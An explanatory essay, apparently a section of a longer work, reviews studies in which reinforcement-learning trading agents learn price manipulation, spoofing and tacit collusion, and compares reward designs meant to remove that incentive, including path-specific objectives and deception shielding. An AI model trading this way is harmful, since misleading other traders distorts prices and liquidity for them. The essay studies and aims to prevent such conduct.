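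## Do agents rewarded only for profit learn to earn it by moving prices?

Wang and colleagues wrote their spoofer's strategy, so their simulations show that spoofing can be profitable but not whether a learning agent would discover it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to find out. In 2016 Enrique Martínez-Miranda, Frank McGroarty and Edward Tsang gave an agent a ready-made set of honest and manipulative actions, including spoofing, and let it learn when each was profitable under different fees and penalties. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-performing strategies. In an artificial market with trend-following traders, it arrived at a pump-and-dump pattern.

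Tsaknaki and colleagues used a market with no other traders. A rule sets how the price responds to the agent's orders, so it's easy to work out where any profit comes from.

### A market with a built-in opportunity

The agent trades one asset at 21 successive steps and has to finish with no position. At step $t$ it buys $v_t$ units, or sells if $v_t$ is negative, and the price changes as follows:

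$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \sigma\xi_t, \qquad f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

Here $f$ is the trade's lasting price impact, and $\sigma\xi_t$ is an unpredictable random movement. The agent pays $S_{t-1}+\kappa v_t$ per unit, so a larger trade gets a worse price, but this extra cost doesn't affect later prices. Tsaknaki and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.0001, $\kappa$ to 0.0003 and $\delta$ to 0.1.

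If $\delta$ were 1, a trade twice as large would move the price twice as far. At 0.1, the size of a trade hardly changes how far it moves the price. Selling 20 units at once lowers the price only 1.35 times as much as selling one unit, while buying 20 units one at a time raises it 20 times as much as buying one. The agent can therefore push the price up by buying slowly and then sell everything at once, which lowers it only slightly. Mani's profit depended on purchases moving the price more than sales, but in this market they move it equally, and the asymmetry is between slow and fast trading. Selling slowly and then buying everything back at once works just as well.

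Let $q_t$ be the number of units the agent holds after step $t$. The formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues derive for the expected profit of a round trip then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}] = \sum_{t=1}^{20} f(v_t)\,q_t \;-\; \kappa\sum_{t=1}^{21} v_t^2$$

Each trade moves the price by $f(v_t)$, and the agent gains that amount on every unit it holds, minus the cost of trading. The agent can't predict the random price movements, so its forecast profit is zero on average. It has no resting orders, so it makes no liquidity profit. Any expected profit in this market is therefore own-impact profit.

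Tsaknaki and colleagues call such an opportunity a dynamic arbitrage, meaning the profitable round trip in Huberman and Stanzl's definition. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, it can lose money on any particular round trip, because the price also moves at random.

No such opportunity exists if impact is proportional to size. With $\delta = 1$, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}] = -\left(\kappa - \frac{\theta}{2}\right)\sum_t v_t^2$$

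which is negative for every round trip at the chosen values of $\theta$ and $\kappa$. So Tsaknaki and colleagues put the opportunity into the market when they chose $\delta = 0.1$. Their experiment tests whether an agent can find it.

The agent can earn little by moving prices. If it buys the same quantity $\alpha$ at each of the first 20 steps and sells everything at the last one, its expected profit is $0.021\,\alpha^{1.1} - 0.126\,\alpha^2$, which is largest when $\alpha$ is about 0.07. At that size, the price pushes earn 0.0011 and trading costs are 0.0006, leaving a profit of 0.0005. Buying 0.18 units at each of 18 steps and selling the position over the last three doubles the profit to about 0.0010. For comparison, the price typically moves by 0.003 in a single step at the middle of the three volatilities in the experiment.

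### What the agent learned

The agent uses deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two neural networks together, one to choose how much to trade and the other to estimate the total reward that will follow from that choice. The agent observes only its inventory, the time and the price. It isn't told that its own orders move the price.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent on 500 round trips. At first it alternated between buying and selling. By the end of training it bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last one, and its trades had become smaller.

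They compared it with a conventional trader that knows the form of the price rule but estimates $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$ from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases, then uses a numerical optimiser to find the best strategy for its estimates. The table gives the average profit over 1,000 simulated round trips, in units of 0.0001. For the traders that estimate these parameters, the figure is an average over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

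| Trader | Low volatility (0.002) | Middle volatility (0.003) | High volatility (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 round trips | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 500 purchases | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 5,000 purchases | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimiser with the true values | 23 | 25 | 48 |

The learning agent made a statistically significant profit at low and middle volatility. The optimiser with 500 purchases lost hundreds of times more than anyone could have gained. The losses were probably so large because its estimates were poor (at middle volatility it put $\delta$ at 0.79 on average) and a trader that underestimates its costs trades far too much. With 5,000 purchases, the optimiser beat the learning agent at low volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues also count it as profitable at middle volatility, but only 5% of its repetitions gave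 a significant result, about as many as chance would produce.

At high volatility nobody made a significant profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that volatility prevents the agent from exploiting the opportunity, but I think it mostly makes the profit hard to detect.

The formula for expected profit doesn't contain $\sigma$, so the same trades earn the same amount on average in a calm market and a turbulent one. The standard deviation of the agent's profit was 0.0051, 0.0077 and 0.0434 at the three volatilities, almost exactly in proportion to them, which suggests that the agent traded similar amounts each time. If its true average profit at high volatility was 0.0005 per round trip, it would take about 30,000 round trips to distinguish this from zero, and the test used 1,000. With too few round trips, a builder checking the agent's results could also easily miss the manipulation.

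Tsaknaki and colleagues print a reward formula that makes it harder to say what the agent discovered. A purchase costs money, so a reward equal to the agent's cash flow should subtract the price times the quantity bought. The printed formula adds it, which rewards the agent for buying at a high price. They report that the agent learns to buy under this formula and to sell when they reverse the sign. Both directions are equally profitable in this market. But the agent has to close its position at the last step, so an agent that traded steadily in one direction for any reason would end up with the right pattern of trades.

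The agent also had to learn to trade small amounts. Buying equal quantities 20 times and selling once loses money if each purchase exceeds about 0.14 units, and the agent could trade up to 15 units at a time. An agent that maximised the printed reward at each step would buy the maximum at almost any price, but this one didn't. If the sign in the printed reward is a misprint, the agent learned the whole strategy from profit; otherwise, the experiment is weaker evidence that profit alone leads to manipulation.

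### A market without the opportunity

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) analyses a market in which trading slowly has the same effect as trading quickly. Many cryptocurrency exchanges use an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by a formula. In the version Aldridge studies, the formula keeps the product of the two asset quantities constant.

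Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and $10,000, so the price is $100. If a trader pays in $1,000, the pool has $11,000 and must keep 90.91 coins under the formula. The trader receives the other 9.09 coins, and the price rises to $121. If the trader then returns those coins, the pool pays back exactly $1,000 before fees and the price returns to $100. Splitting either trade into pieces makes no difference. After fees the trader loses money, so there is no dynamic arbitrage.

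Aldridge then adds herd-followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Other traders can profit by buying with the herd and selling one period later. Their expected profit per period is how far the herd moves the price, times the probability that the price keeps moving in the same direction, minus a fee. Trading against the herd always loses money. Aldridge shows that profit-seeking agents in this market end up either all trading with the herd or all staying out, depending on how many traded with it at the start.

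Each rider is too small to affect the price, so the profit split would count all of its gain as forecast profit. Together, though, the riders make the trend more persistent. If the herd's orders move the price by one standard deviation of the news, Aldridge's formula gives an 84.1% chance that the direction persists when nobody rides, and 86.3% when there are as many riders as herd-followers. About 2.5% of the riders' profit before fees therefore comes from their combined price impact.

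The assumption that every rider is small also excludes the agent that bought 10 units and misled its followers. In a pool like this, an agent large enough to start a price rise by itself could buy, wait for the herd to follow, and sell. Its profit would be own-impact profit, even though the agent's impact cancels out when nobody else reacts.

### Speculators that inflate a price together

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study large speculators. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises two of their experiments, which put several learning agents in the same simulated market. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the expected payoff from each action in each situation. After each action, the algorithm uses the result to update the matching estimate. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

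In the simpler experiment, the agents receive information about an asset's value and choose how much to trade on it. They could compete, which would push the price quickly towards that value, or they could each trade less and share a larger profit. They traded less when the market had little noise or a lot of it, but not when the noise was moderate. With little noise, each agent learned that aggressive trading would move the price past a threshold and cause the others to trade aggressively too. With a lot of noise, a few bad outcomes led the agents to avoid aggressive trading.

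Suppose, in the example from Kyle's model, that two insiders know an asset priced at $100 is worth $110, and that price impact stays at half a cent per share. If they compete, each buys 667 shares, the price rises to about $106.67, and each makes about $2,200. If they collude, each buys 500 shares, the price rises to $105, and each makes $2,500, made up of $3,750 of forecast profit and −$1,250 of own-impact profit. Collusion is more profitable because it reduces the cost of moving the price.

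A reward that penalised gains from price impact would therefore do nothing to stop the collusion. Goldstein reports that collusion also reduced both liquidity and the amount of information in prices, the two harms in Kyle and Viswanathan's definition of manipulation. The agents had no explicit intent to collude, so whether the definition applies depends on what counts as intent in a program.

The other experiment, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), gives the agents some ability to anticipate how their actions affect later situations, which Goldstein calls AI planning. The market has a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price, and investors who buy when prices rise. When the fundamental value rises, the speculators buy aggressively together and push the price above it. The trend-following investors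 buy too. Then the speculators sell, and the price falls back to the fundamental value. Agents without planning didn't do this. Goldstein says the planning agents coordinated without communicating, through a mechanism somewhat like the threshold in the collusion experiment.

The speculators profit both from forecasting the price and from moving it. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The speculators buy at an average of 103, the price peaks at 120, and they sell at an average of 115, making 12 per unit. Had they not affected the price, they would have made 10 by buying at 100 and selling at 110, so 10 is forecast profit and 2 is own-impact profit. They pushed the price to 120 even though their own information implied a value of 110, but a builder who looked at total profit would see mostly successful forecasting.

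Separating manipulative from legitimate profit is harder for one speculator than for the group. To find the price without that agent, a builder would rerun the market without its orders. If the other agents treat the missing orders as a deviation and start trading aggressively to punish it, the difference between the two runs would include the effect of a punishment that didn't happen in the original run.

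Goldstein illustrates the manipulation with a single price path, which doesn't show how often agents settle on it or how much they earn. The example does show that a group of agents can learn manipulation even when it isn't an explicit part of their reward. The learning algorithm also matters, because Q-learning without planning didn't produce the bubble in the same market.

### A market maker that learns to spoof

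In the doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, which builds on work with Álvaro Cartea and Patrick Chang, García Arenas (2025) works out the best strategy in a model of the order book instead of training one agent and watching it. If that strategy is manipulative, any algorithm that finds it will manipulate. The result therefore doesn't depend on one algorithm's quirks, but it doesn't show how long an algorithm would need to find the strategy.

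The market maker in the model posts orders at the best bid and the best ask. It observes only its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. Its reward is the present value of its expected wealth, minus a penalty for holding inventory, so it isn't quite rewarded for profit alone.

The list of actions doesn't include a manipulative one, but the market maker can post orders on both sides of the book. A large order to buy makes the book buy-heavy. Other traders read this as a sign that the price will rise, and more of them arrive to buy immediately. A market maker that wants to sell can therefore post a large order to buy alongside its order to sell, then cancel the large order once the order to sell has traded. García Arenas finds in Nasdaq data that an order to sell is most likely to trade when the book is buy-heavy.

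García Arenas derives the conditions under which manipulation is the best strategy, checks them with data on Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla shares, and concludes that algorithms will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's order book. Manipulation also persists under several changes to the model, such as a finite trading period or a trend in the fundamental value. Two market makers that both use learning algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation.

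The market maker manipulates more often when it is more tolerant of inventory risk, even though manipulation helps it get rid of unwanted inventory. This is probably because somebody may accept the large order before the market maker cancels it. A market maker that wants to sell would then own even more shares, which matters less if it doesn't mind holding them. If so, the inventory penalty that many builders include to control risk also discourages manipulation, but an agent rewarded only for profit doesn't have one.

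This case is a problem for the profit split. Suppose the bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.10, and the market maker has bought 100 shares at the bid. It posts an order to sell them at $10.10 and a large order to buy at $10.00, which makes the book buy-heavy. Somebody buys the 100 shares, giving the market maker a $10 profit, and it cancels the large order. The mid price was $10.05 throughout, so the identity records $10 of liquidity profit and no own-impact profit. The spoof order made the sale more likely but did not change its price.

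A builder who compared only prices with and without the agent's orders would classify the spoofing as ordinary market making. To detect the gain, the builder would also need to know which of the agent's trades would have happened without the spoof order. If that order raised the chance of selling from 20% to 40%, half of the expected spread on the sale came from manipulation. Paired runs like Wang and colleagues' would measure this change in a simulator.

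The Nasdaq evidence has the same weakness as Fabre and Challet's estimates for Bitcoin, because good news may cause both the buy-heavy book and the purchases that follow. With no news behind it, a large order might then attract fewer buyers than the data suggest. If many algorithms learned to spoof, traders might also stop relying on the book, as some did in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

### A manipulator by design

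An agent's label can be misleading about what it learned. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (*Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, 2026) trained what they call a rational arbitrageur, a herd-follower and a manipulator on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The manipulator's reward is its return, adjusted for risk and trading costs, plus a bonus for turnover. They describe this agent as a stylised stand-in for wash trading (trading with oneself to create the appearance of activity) and front-running.

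The agent trades a lot because the bonus rewards trading. It also can't manipulate prices, because its orders don't affect the recorded prices it trades at. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent rewarded for profit would learn to move prices.

It does compare how the three strategies lose money. The manipulators had the fewest spells of large hourly losses, but theirs lasted longest. Aldridge and colleagues drew this comparison by looking at charts, and they give conflicting accounts of whether they trained each agent once or five times. They present the results as motivation for later tests.

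### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein thinks simulations of AI traders are more informative than laboratory experiments with people, because an algorithm doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. That is a good reason to expect the same algorithm to behave the same way in the same market. But the researchers chose how the rest of the simulated market reacts, and the profits described here depend on those reactions. A real market might have fewer trend-followers, or arbitrageurs with more money.

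Tsaknaki and colleagues make a narrower claim, that an agent can find manipulation where the market allows it. Whether real markets allow their strategy depends on the lasting part of price impact. Their model assumes that this lasting impact grows less than proportionally with the size of a trade. That is a stronger assumption than the finding of the several studies they cite, which concerns the immediate impact of an individual trade. In the real-market studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues summarise, roughly a third of the price increase disappears soon after the buying stops. If each push in the model immediately lost a third of its size, the best profit from 20 equal purchases and one sale would fall by about 60%.

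The model also has no spread. A spread above 0.0006, only a fifth of the typical one-step price movement at middle volatility, would make every strategy of this shape unprofitable. This suggests that the opportunity is fragile, but it doesn't rule the strategy out, because the most liquid shares may well have smaller spreads.

None of these agents had an external interest, which would make manipulation much more rewarding. Buying 0.07 units 20 times and selling once leaves the final price about 0.0014 higher. An agent that also held contracts on 10 units, settled at that price, would gain 0.014 on them, about 28 times its profit from trading. It could also raise the settlement price by selling slowly or not at all. The Polymarket accounts suggest that people already trade like this when a contract settles on a single price, so an agent rewarded for the total value of its account might find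 this strategy without much difficulty.

Learning in a live market would be expensive, however. At middle volatility, an agent would need about 950 round trips to distinguish a profit of 0.0005 from luck. One round trip with purchases of 0.5 units instead of 0.07 loses as much as 40 good ones earn. Builders therefore have a strong reason to train agents first in simulators, where they learn whatever the simulator's price rule rewards.

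An agent could carry that habit into a market with a different price-impact rule. Suppose it learned to buy 0.07 units 20 times and then sell them all at once in a simulator with $\delta = 0.1$, and its builder then used it in a market where impact is proportional to size. By the formula for $\delta = 1$, it would lose about 0.0005 per round trip, roughly as much as it gained in the simulator. It would still push the price up and down, at least until further training on its losses taught it to stop.

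## What reward would follow from each definition?

The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained learned to push prices because that was the best way to earn its reward. Builders often change a reward by adding terms that guide the agent while it learns. The best-understood of these terms can't remove the incentive to push prices, because they don't change which strategy is best.

### Shaping in the strict sense

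Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved which added terms have this property. The builder gives every state $s$, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the builder adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Here $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 by which the agent discounts a reward that arrives one step later. Whatever potentials the builder picks, the strategies that are best with the added terms are exactly those that were best without them.

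Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the builder adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A bicycle that goes forward and then back gains 2 and loses 1, so it can collect points forever without arriving. Something similar happened to Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route fix the problem. A move forward still adds 3, but a move back now subtracts 3, so returning to the same place earns nothing extra. According to slides from Brown University (2024), the general condition without discounting is that the added terms must sum to zero around any loop.

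The proof shows that the added terms lower the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added term may change the best strategy, unless the builder knows more about the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based terms makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different initial estimates. The terms can therefore affect how quickly an agent learns, and a badly chosen potential might delay its discovery of manipulation, but it wouldn't make manipulation any less profitable.

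*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) uses reward shaping only to speed up learning. The market maker's basic reward is the cash flow from its trades, minus a penalty for holding inventory. The shaping term adds the change in the inventory's value at the mid price. These additions cancel over an episode, but without them the reward would reflect the effect of price movements only at the end. Some simulated traders buy when the order book is buy-heavy, and the agent's own orders count towards that balance. If spoofing is profitable in this market, the added term would probably just help the agent discover it sooner.

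One of their variants lets the agent finish with unsold inventory, valued at the mid price. That final valuation doesn't cancel, so it isn't shaping. It would reward an agent like Mani for stopping on day ten with unsold shares, valued at a price he had pushed up himself.

Removing a bonus may not remove manipulation either. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) trained an agent with a bonus for each manipulation cycle, then retrained it on its final return alone. The retrained agent still went through 6 to 11 cycles, compared with 8 to 10 before, and its return rose from 43% to 51%. The bonus had only made training faster. Manipulation was the most profitable strategy, so preventing it requires changing the objective.

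### Four rewards

Let $P_F$ be an agent's forecast profit, $P_L$ its liquidity profit and $P_I$ its own-impact profit, including any own-impact gain on contracts. The economists and lawyers who proposed the definitions weren't designing rewards, so translating the definitions takes some interpretation. Four candidates are:

1. **Plain profit**, $P_F+P_L+P_I$.
2. **Forecast and liquidity profit only**, $P_F+P_L$.
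3. **An impact-gain charge**, $P_F+P_L+P_I-\max(0,P_I)$, which subtracts own-impact profit only when it is positive. This is close to the modellers' round-trip definition.
4. **A distortion charge**, which subtracts positive own-impact profit only if the agent's orders moved the price away from the fundamental value.

The table applies these rewards to the earlier examples.

| What the agent does | Plain profit | Forecast and liquidity only | Impact-gain charge | Distortion charge |
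|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Buys 10 units before good news and sells after it | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| B. Buys 10, misleads followers into buying, and sells | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Makes the same trades as B, but the asset is worth 110 and the followers are right | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| D. Buys and sells 10 with resting orders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E. Lifts a closing price while holding 100 contracts | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

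An agent trained on plain profit gets the same reward for a dollar made by misleading people as for a dollar made by forecasting, and in these examples it would make the most by manipulating the closing price.

Rewarding only forecast and liquidity profit, though it seems the natural way to reward knowledge and service, can encourage an agent to trade too much. It leaves out own-impact profit, which is normally negative because most traders lose money by moving the price. An agent that buys $N$ units before the good news makes a profit of $10N - N^2/2$, which is largest at 10 units, but its reward would be $10N$, which keeps growing with $N$. At 30 units it would lose 150 and get a reward of 300. At 50 units it would lose 750 and push the price to 125 before the news, which is 15 above the asset's value. Without the agent, the price would have been only 10 below that value, so a reward meant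 to prevent distortion would increase it.

The impact-gain charge avoids this because the agent still bears any losses from its impact. Its best trade before the news is 10 units, the same as with plain profit. But an honest agent whose followers are right about the asset gets nothing.

That agent can still earn its 50 if it keeps its 10 units until news confirms that the asset is worth 110. The price would then be 110 even without the agent, so its forecast profit is 100 and its own-impact profit is −50. The agent that misled its followers can't do this, because no such news arrives. The charge therefore makes the honest agent wait until its information is public, which ties up money and exposes it to other price movements. If the training session ends before the news, the agent earns nothing.

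The charge also leaves the manipulator with a reward of 0, the same as for doing nothing, so training gives it no reason to stop once it has started. Doubling the charge would make the reward −50, but it would also make the builder's errors more harmful. Suppose an honest agent foresees good news, and the builder mistakenly thinks the price would have stayed at 100 without that agent. The builder would record an own-impact profit of 50, and the doubled charge would make the honest agent's reward −50.

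The distortion charge fits a distinction drawn by the economist Craig Pirrong, who wrote that manipulation "distorts prices, rather than merely moves them". Trading on private information also moves prices, but towards the fundamental value. Of the four rewards, only the one with the distortion charge treats all five examples properly. However, the builder has to know the fundamental value to compute the charge, which is realistic only in some simulators.

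Even then, the builder has to decide what counts as moving a price away from its value. If the test is whether the price error at the peak is larger than it would have been without the agent, an informed agent can overshoot without penalty. When the asset is worth 110 and the price would otherwise be 100, the agent can push it to 120 and leave the error at 10. A finer rule would penalize whatever the agent gained from pushing the price beyond 110.

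The loss-based definition leads to a much narrower reward. Brattle's *Losing Money to Increase Profits* (2011) argued that adopting this definition would reduce uncertainty for enforcement agencies and companies' compliance staff. A matching reward would cancel the agent's gain on its contracts from its own price impact whenever the trades that set the settlement price lost money. This changes only the closing-price example, and only if the builder judges the purchases separately from the sales, because the agent pays 25 more for its ten units than they are worth but gets the 25 back when it sells them.

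None of these rewards catches a spoof order that only helps another order to trade, because the formula counts the gain as liquidity profit.

### Charging for a whole round trip

Learning agents usually get a reward at every step, but penalizing own-impact profit at every step would penalize honest traders for money they never make. Buying raises the price, so each purchase immediately gives the agent a paper gain on the units it already holds, and an honest trader soon loses this gain.

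The next table follows the agent that foresaw good news and the agent that misled its followers, valuing their holdings at the mid price.

| Stage | Own-impact profit so far, good news | Own-impact profit so far, misled followers |
|---|---|---|
| After buying 10 units | +25 | +25 |
| After the price reaches 110 | −25 | +75 |
| After selling them | −50 | +50 |

If the builder penalizes every increase and never returns any of the penalty, the honest agent's penalty is 25, half of its profit. The manipulator's penalty is 75, more than it made. An agent trained this way might learn to avoid buying altogether.

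The builder could wait until the round trip is over and charge for the total if it is positive, so the honest agent is charged 0 and the manipulator 50. The agent would then have to work out which of its many trades caused the charge. A better method is to keep a running total and make the charge so far equal to that total whenever it is positive, and zero otherwise. The honest agent is charged 25 after buying and gets it back when the news arrives. The manipulator's charge rises to 25 and then 75, and falls to 50 when it sells. Shaping is useful here because it delivers the charge earlier without changing the objective, which the final charge sets. The agent has to observe the running total, because the potential must be a function of the agent's state.

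The accounting period can also be too long. Suppose an agent trades ahead of good news in the morning, with an own-impact profit of −50, and misleads followers in the afternoon, with an own-impact profit of +50. Over the whole day, the cost of the morning's honest trading offsets the gain from the afternoon's manipulation, so the agent is not charged and keeps all 100 of its profit.

Starting a new total whenever the agent's inventory returns to zero would separate these two round trips. But the agent could defeat that rule by holding one unit all day. A market maker may always hold some inventory, so its round trips overlap and any division between them is somewhat arbitrary.

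The total must also include every position that gains from the price. If the agent raises a closing price and then has to sell at 100, it loses 25 on its trades and gains 500 on its contracts. A charge based on the trades alone would never apply.

### A penalty for the two harms

Kyle and Viswanathan's definition requires a different kind of reward, because it isn't about the source of the profit. A penalty based on the two harms could look like this:

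$$\text{reward} = \text{profit} - k\,\min\big(\max(0,\Delta E),\;\max(0,\Delta C)\big)$$

$\Delta E$ is how much the agent increases the average price error (the gap between the market price and the fundamental value). $\Delta C$ is how much it increases the average cost per unit for others to trade a standard quantity. The penalty is zero unless both are positive, and $k$ sets its weight. An agent that does both kinds of harm is penalized even if it loses money.

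Under Kyle and Viswanathan's test, a regulator doesn't have to weigh price accuracy against liquidity, but a builder who turns the test into a penalty does, because they have to decide how much to penalize a given amount of harm to each. This formula bases the penalty on the smaller of the two harms. A fixed penalty for harming both would be simpler, but an agent that had already done a little harm would get no extra penalty for doing a lot.

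The builder would need to measure the fundamental value, the price without the agent, and other people's trading costs with and without the agent. The costs would have to be based on what others actually paid, because the orders on display can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' smaller market, counting displayed orders would suggest that the spoofer's 200 units had made buying interest about eighteen times as deep, even though nobody could ever trade against those units.

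Some of the harm to liquidity also appears only once other traders expect manipulation, as the students did in Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's laboratory experiment. Comparing sessions with and without the agent would miss this harm if the simulated traders never learn. The builder would need to let one population of traders adapt to the agent and compare it with a population that was never exposed to the agent.

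Accuracy also has to be averaged over time. When the honest agent sells after the good news, it pushes the price from 110 down to 105, away from the value. But before the news the agent had halved the price error from 10 to 5, so its overall effect on accuracy depends on how long each error lasted.

The penalty would apply to both misleading followers and lifting a closing price if liquidity gets worse. If manipulating a closing price improves liquidity, as Dai and colleagues found for Bitcoin, the agent would keep the full 500.

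The penalty leaves out intent. An agent could do both kinds of harm by accident, and Kyle and Viswanathan wouldn't call that manipulation. A builder might want to discourage accidental harm anyway, but following their definition closely also requires asking what the agent is trying to do.

### Removing the incentive to influence others

One way to approach intent is to train the agent so that it gains nothing from influencing other people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is easy to harm deliberately and hard to write a good reward for, like a person's political beliefs. One of their examples is a market price, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

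The method starts from a diagram of which things affect which. If the agent's action affects the delicate part, and the delicate part affects the reward, the agent has an incentive to control the delicate part. The builder cuts the link from the action to the delicate part. In practice, a simulation calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

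In one illustration of path-specific objectives, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and a short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with a path-specific objective goes the long way, unless the person is already in the river, in which case it takes the short path even if it knocked the person in by accident. A trading agent trained like this would have no incentive to push a price, though it might well take advantage of a price that someone else had pushed or that it had moved itself while experimenting.

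If the builder treats the price as delicate and sending no orders as the default, the agent's reward is what its trades would have made at the price that would have held if it had sent no orders. That is forecast profit, so the agent would overtrade for the same reason as before. Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to change the delicate part makes an agent safe only if that part is stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to damage it as a side effect. A market price isn't stable when the agent trades as if buying 50 units costs no more per unit than buying one.

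In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

They also suggest simpler defaults for builders who can't simulate the whole environment, such as assuming that the delicate part doesn't change. For a trading agent, assuming a fixed price would remove all reward for forecasting. They explain that experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, although a simulator can calculate them under certain assumptions. A builder who trains the agent in a live market therefore still has to estimate what the price would have been without the agent.

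A better choice might be to treat other traders' beliefs as delicate, but not the mechanical effect of the agent's orders. The builder would calculate the reward from a blind run, where nobody reacts to the agent's orders. The rewards for the five examples would be 50, 0, 0, 2 and 500. The agent would pay for its own price impact and gain nothing by misleading people. It could still manipulate a closing price, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so the builder would have to treat the settlement price as delicate too.

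This reward also gives nothing to the honest agent whose followers correctly infer that the asset is worth 110. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the same problem in one of two small games. In the first, a player is usually strong but sometimes weak, and when weak it bluffs so that its opponent won't attack. Cutting the link between its move and the opponent's decision made it play honestly. In the second, a player sees a number and reports it to someone who bets on it. The player can earn only by influencing the bet, so an agent trained with the link cut learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

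Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, in which the training algorithm checks every new strategy for deception before adopting it. In their definition, a player deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief, and the deceiver doesn't share that belief. Shielding produced the best honest strategy in both games. They describe the games as simplistic, each with a single step and an opponent that never changes its strategy. Their algorithm also checks every possible situation, which may not be feasible in a larger problem. In a market, shielding would also require knowing whether the followers' belief was false, so it would depend on the fundamental value, as the distortion charge does. Unlike the charge, it would not block an agent that was honestly wrong about the asset.

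According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it maximise its objective. If an agent's reward doesn't depend on its influence over other traders' beliefs, it can't intend to mislead them in this sense. Its trades may still make the price less accurate and the market less liquid, so a builder who cares about both intent and harm might need a path-specific objective and a penalty for those two harms.

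*MONA* (2025) removes more of the agent's incentives. It trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval of that action, and proves that this removes the incentive to control later states. The agent would have no reason to buy now to mislead people and sell to them later. But it would have no reason of its own to buy before good news, so the overseer would have to recognise good forecasts and approve the trades based on them. If the immediate reward values the agent's holdings at the current mid price, the agent would still gain 25 at once by buying ten units, which raises the price.

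### What published trading agents learn from

Nobody seems to have published a trading agent trained on a reward that separates out own-impact profit. The closest is a market maker by Spooner, Fearnley, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*. They divided its profit into the spread it earned and the change in the value of its inventory, and compared three rewards. One was plain profit, another reduced both gains and losses on inventory, and the third reduced only the gains:

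$$\text{reward} = \text{profit} - \max(0,\ \eta \times \text{inventory} \times \text{change in mid price})$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. They wanted the agent to earn the spread instead of speculating. On ten European stocks, reducing only the gains made daily profits less variable for every stock, although average profit was higher for only five of them.

This reward resembles the impact-gain charge, but it doesn't depend on why the price changed. With $\eta$ at 0.6, the value Spooner and colleagues used for that comparison, the agent that foresaw good news and the agent that misled its followers would each get a reward of 5 instead of 50, so the reward discourages forecasting as much as manipulation. Spooner and colleagues also trained their agent on recorded data, where its orders couldn't affect the price, so it had no gains from its own impact to lose.

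Later market-making agents use similar rewards for the same purpose. *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) removes unrealised gains and adds half the spread whenever a resting order trades. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) gives separate rewards for trading at a good price and for changes in the value of inventory, and penalises large positions. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several such rewards and found that an agent trained on plain profit did much worse than the others in both profit and inventory management. There are therefore good commercial reasons to split an agent's profit, but these splits are designed to control risk, not to identify manipulation.

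*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) changes a trading agent's reward to prevent manipulation, using a program that recognises order sequences that resemble spoofing. That reward depends on the pattern of the orders, not on where the profit came from.

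## Would an agent trained on such a reward stop manipulating?

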